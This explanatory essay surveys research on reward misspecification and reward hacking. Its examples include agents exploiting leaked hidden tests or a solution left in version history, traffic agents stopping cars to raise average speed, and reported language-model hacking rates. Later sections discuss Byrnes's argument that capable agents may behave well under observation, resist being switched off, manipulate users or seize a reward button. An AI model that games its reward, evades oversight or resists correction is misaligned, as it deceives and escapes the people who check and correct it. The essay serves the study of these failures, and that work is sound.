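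Checks before training can also miss faults outside the reward formula. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training organisations of AI agents, describes training environments that needed 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during training, even though the developers had audited the environments beforehand. One programming environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct solution in the project's version history. An agent could use such leaks to earn the reward without solving the problem, even if the reward formula was exactly what its author intended. The developers kept auditing the environments throughout training by studying records of what the agents did.

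## What a wrong trade-off does when the agent is capable

A faulty reward may do little harm while the agent is weak, because a bunny that can barely find its food probably won't find a loophole in its reward. A more capable agent gets closer to the best policy for its reward, which can do more harm if the reward is wrong. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent raises its training reward at the expense of what the designer wanted, as the house robot did by jumping in and out of its plug. They call the training reward the *proxy* and the designer's real standard the *true reward*, which in experiments is the task metric.

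### A wrong weight, a missing goal or a poor measure

A reward can include the right goals but weight them wrongly, for instance by setting the penalty for death equal to the reward for 5 meals when the owner would say 20. It can leave out a goal, such as water. It can also measure a goal badly, for instance by rewarding the bunny whenever it can't see the wolf, even if the bunny has only looked away.

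Leaving a goal out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, but a designer can't fix the omission just by changing a number, as they could with a wrong weight. Someone has to think of the missing goal first, and a better measure may not exist.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt deliberately put such errors into nine rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, the arcade game Riverraid and insulin treatment for diabetes. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

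| Simulation | Fault in the reward | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Wrong weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Poor measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Poor measure | Yes | Yes |
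| COVID | Too little weight on health | Wrong weight | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost ignored | Missing goal | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth flying | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Poor measure | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost | Poor measure | Yes | No |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars that have to merge onto a highway. The designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Stopping can produce a higher average speed. In an invented example with 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, merging might slow everyone to 25 metres per second. If the car on the ramp stays put, its passenger never gets to work, but the others can drive at 30 and the average is 20 × 30/21,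 or 28.6.

Some of the other failures are more debatable. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions before many people were visibly ill. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it might have angered the public. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. The larger network's treatment cost more than it saved, but a patient who could afford it might prefer it. Whether the agent failed depends on the trade-off the researchers chose for the true reward.

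In Riverraid, by contrast, agents rewarded for surviving without shooting flew better as their networks grew, and they also scored more points. Some, however, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start.

Only one of the four wrong weights led to a fall in the true reward, compared with four of the other five errors. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a general rate, and network size is only one kind of capability. Longer training can also make an agent more capable, and with too little weight on smooth flying, it first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

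Checking sample runs might not have exposed these faults, because in most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, even in fully trained agents. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and each detector they listed scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

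### Do better models cheat more?

More recent tests on language models have given conflicting results about the effect of capability. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a hacking rate of 8 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 45 to 50 per cent for models with 7 or 8 billion. The smallest model had hardly learned to predict what the evaluator would accept, while the larger ones could predict it much better.

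*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in programming agents. Strong and weak models passed nearly all the tests they could see, but stronger ones passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between visible and hidden results shrank with capability but did not disappear. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models and better rewards both reduced hacking, but the best combination, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9 per cent.

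These results may be compatible if agents cheat when cheating brings more reward than honest work. Suppose an agent can repair a program properly 30 per cent of the time and fake a repair 80 per cent of the time, for the same reward. Faking brings more reward on average, but once the agent can repair the program 95 per cent of the time, honest work does. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports this explanation. Its models stopped hacking for a while, then resumed when correct solutions brought too little reward. When the researchers let fewer correct answers count towards each training step, the hacking came back sooner.

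Skill doesn't help if the shortcut earns more reward than the intended behaviour, as it did for the cars on the ramp. A wrong exchange rate causes this kind of problem. If the reward treats a death as equal to losing 5 meals, a bunny that takes too many risks does so because that is the best policy for its reward, not because the proper task is too hard. A better learner will follow that policy more closely.

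The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) predicts that hacking will get worse with capability because a single score can't distinguish all the behaviours that people value differently, but the *SpecBench* results show that this doesn't always happen. The effect of more optimisation also varies. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied programs that generate many answers and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. As the number of answers grew, the true reward often rose and then fell, but in some cases it recovered late.

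### What happens to a goal that the reward omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when leaving out a goal must eventually do harm. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always wants more of each, but the robot's reward covers only some of them. The result applies under these assumptions:

- The features compete for limited resources.
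- Each feature has diminishing returns, so the more there is of it, the less satisfaction another unit brings for the resources it uses.
- The robot keeps going until its reward is as high as the resources allow, or raises it without limit.
- At least one missing feature can fall very low.

The exact condition behind the first two is that, for any level of satisfaction u, the possible states at least as good as u form a closed and bounded set. The proof then takes four steps:

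1. Choose any level u, however low.
2. Among the possible states at least as good as u, find the one with the highest robot reward. One exists because the set is closed and bounded.
3. From there, the robot can take a little from the missing feature and spend the freed resources on a rewarded one, which raises its reward.
4. The new state has a higher reward than any state at least as good as u, so it must be worse than u. A robot that gets close enough to its maximum reward therefore ends up below u.

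For a small case, let f be food and s safety, with the limit f² + s ≤ 100, and let the owner's satisfaction be f + s. Each extra unit of food uses up more safety than the last. The best balance is f = 0.5 and s = 99.75, for a satisfaction of 100.25. If the robot's reward covers only food, it drives safety to its minimum:

| Lowest possible safety | Food | Owner's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
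| −300 | 20 | −280 |
| −2,400 | 50 | −2,350 |

Negative safety stands for active harm, such as injuries. The robot will accept 300 units of harm to raise the food from 10 to 20, and the loss is limited only by how bad things can get.

The harm may appear late. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a website that recommends content, whose designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and the reward covers only revenue and engagement. If the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, its development could look like this:

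| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| Later still | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the reward and the true total rise together, so the designers have no reason to worry.

In this example, a wrong weight does less damage than leaving goals out. If the reward includes all four goals but counts revenue and engagement double, the site ends with a true total of 19.0, 5 per cent below the best. If it counts them ten times as much, the total falls to 15.5, close to the result of leaving the other two goals out.

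### Three remedies and their conditions

One remedy is to make the robot leave unchanged every feature that the reward omits. Any gain in reward is then a real gain, provided the reward values the features it includes correctly. But the robot has to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult.

Another is to keep changing the reward so that it covers whatever matters most at the time, measured by how much satisfaction a feature adds for the resources it uses. In the website example, this measure is 1 divided by twice the feature's value. It starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the original reward is right at first. When all four values reach 5, the measure is 0.1 for each, and the designers should stop the robot. This method guarantees improvement only if the robot never wastes resources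 and people update its reward often compared with how fast it changes the world.

If returns diminish smoothly, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each update, the reward covers the features that currently matter most and least, and the robot leaves the others alone. But the designers have to know the current exchange rates between all the features, and the robot must not stop them from changing its reward.

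*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem from economics, where Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards those that are easy to measure. The paper argues that this gets worse as AI agents gain tools, because the number of ways their work can be good or bad grows faster than people can write checks. The proof assumes this growth, but real tools may not combine freely enough to produce it.

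*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares rewards with contracts, which also can't cover every situation. People working under a contract usually consider what their community regards as wrong, even where the contract doesn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need some way to do the same.

### When one reward can safely replace another

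Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that can never mislead. They call a pair of rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards put in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is safe as long as the robot can only clean a room or leave it, with nothing in between. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

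Even the safe proxy fails if the robot can act at random. It ranks cleaning the attic with probability 0.5, which has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5, above cleaning only the kitchen, which has a proxy reward of 0 and a true value of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, if every random policy is allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly the best for the proxy are considered.

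With a finite list of policies, a useful simplified proxy for the true reward usually exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem on this point. The original theorem fails, for instance, when there are only two policies and one has a higher true reward than the other.

By this definition, any error in an exchange rate makes a reward hackable. If a death should count as 20 meals and the reward counts it as 19, the break-even risk for a meal rises from 1 in 21 to 1 in 20, since a bunny that dies also misses the meal. At risks between these two, the bunny will run when it shouldn't, but each such run loses less than 0.05 meals on average. The definition treats this error the same as a disastrous one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It also counts harmless cases in which some complicated policy has a low proxy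 reward and a high true one, even if the agent is unlikely to learn that policy. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a less strict test. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, on which the proxy and true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a reward with human feedback rules out this kind of hacking, under the assumptions of its theorem. Feedback may therefore make a reward good enough to pass this test, even if it can't make the reward perfect.

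### Can designers correct the reward as they go?

David Silver and Richard Sutton rely on this kind of correction in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements such as exam results, heart rate or profit. A neural network would combine these measurements according to the user's goal, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination. If an agent started making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people change the goals they set one another when somebody games the system. They add that such correction doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

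Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replied that tuning can only choose among the available rewards. A reward that combines a hundred measurements has a hundred weights to adjust. If every setting of those weights would lead a very capable agent to do harm, tuning them can't prevent it, a situation Byrnes calls a "100-dimensional snake pit". An agent rewarded for the user's daily steps could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. Adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to force or manipulate the user into approving. Of the three errors, tuning can correct a wrong weight, but not a missing goal or a poor measure.

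Byrnes agrees that developers can fix today's agents by watching them, switching them off, changing the reward and retraining them. He expects this to keep working for some time, but to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. Such an agent would behave well under observation and try to make itself hard to switch off.

A reader of the post objected that reward hacking would also hold back capabilities. Agents that produce convincing but useless research papers aren't worth much, so companies may have to solve the problem before they can build very powerful systems. Byrnes answered that an owner could keep a reward button and press it only after checking that the work had succeeded, for instance by confirming that the money was in the bank. The agent would then be profitable but not safe, because it would work for the owner only until it could seize the button.

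The reader thought that waiting for human approval would lose most of the benefit of automation. But the reader also argued that people could supervise AI systems that do alignment research, because checking work is often much easier than doing it. Byrnes doubts this, since wrong arguments about alignment have convinced plenty of people. Another reader expected corrections to work in every case that developers test but fail in more extreme ones. This reader thought the worst outcome would be for corrections to fail after AI can automate AI research but before it can automate alignment research.

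Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof supports Silver and Sutton as long as people can keep changing the reward. Byrnes objects that a capable agent may prevent this. Experiments like the one with cars on a ramp can't settle the matter, because the cars could only speed up or slow down. Byrnes also hasn't proved that every setting is bad, but gives examples and challenges others to propose a reward without such a flaw. Silver and Sutton's sketch isn't detailed enough to test against that challenge.

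### Rewards modelled on human social drives

Byrnes thinks a better set of rewards probably exists, because most people have drives that make them care about others. In the December 2025 post *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend only on what an agent does and what happens in the world. Such rewards can't penalize a theft that nobody detects. If a theft adds 5 to the agent's reward and getting caught subtracts 20, stealing raises the expected reward whenever the chance of getting caught is below 25 per cent. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers that threshold to 5 per cent but also gives the agent more reason to hide what it does.

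People can feel bad about harm that nobody will ever discover. Byrnes would refuse to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens in return for a small bubble tea, even with no chance of anyone finding out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. In Byrnes's account, the brain learns to recognise other people when they are physically present, and this learning pauses when they are absent. The learned response still reacts to thoughts about absent people, so people don't gradually learn that harming someone far away is fine.

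A reward of this kind would have to respond to what an agent is thinking. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody yet understands the relevant part of the human brain well enough to write it as code, and that designers would need trial and error to set the strength of each drive, since people with extreme settings tend to do badly. Testing would be difficult because an AI might care about other AIs but not about humans. In the comments on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes counts curiosity, reward shaping and inverse reinforcement learning as part of the same field.

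One reader proposed making agents averse to risk instead. If w is the payment an agent receives, its utility would be

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

No payment, however large, can be worth more than 1 to the agent. With α = 0.01 per dollar, a guaranteed 200 dollars is worth 0.86. An attempt to seize everything with an 80 per cent chance of success is worth at most 0.8 if failure brings nothing, so the agent would rather do its job for the money. At a 90 per cent chance it would rebel, unless the owner raised the payment above about 230 dollars. The reader believes that agents couldn't game such a reward. But someone still has to judge which work deserves payment, and training has to produce an agent that values money as the formula describes.
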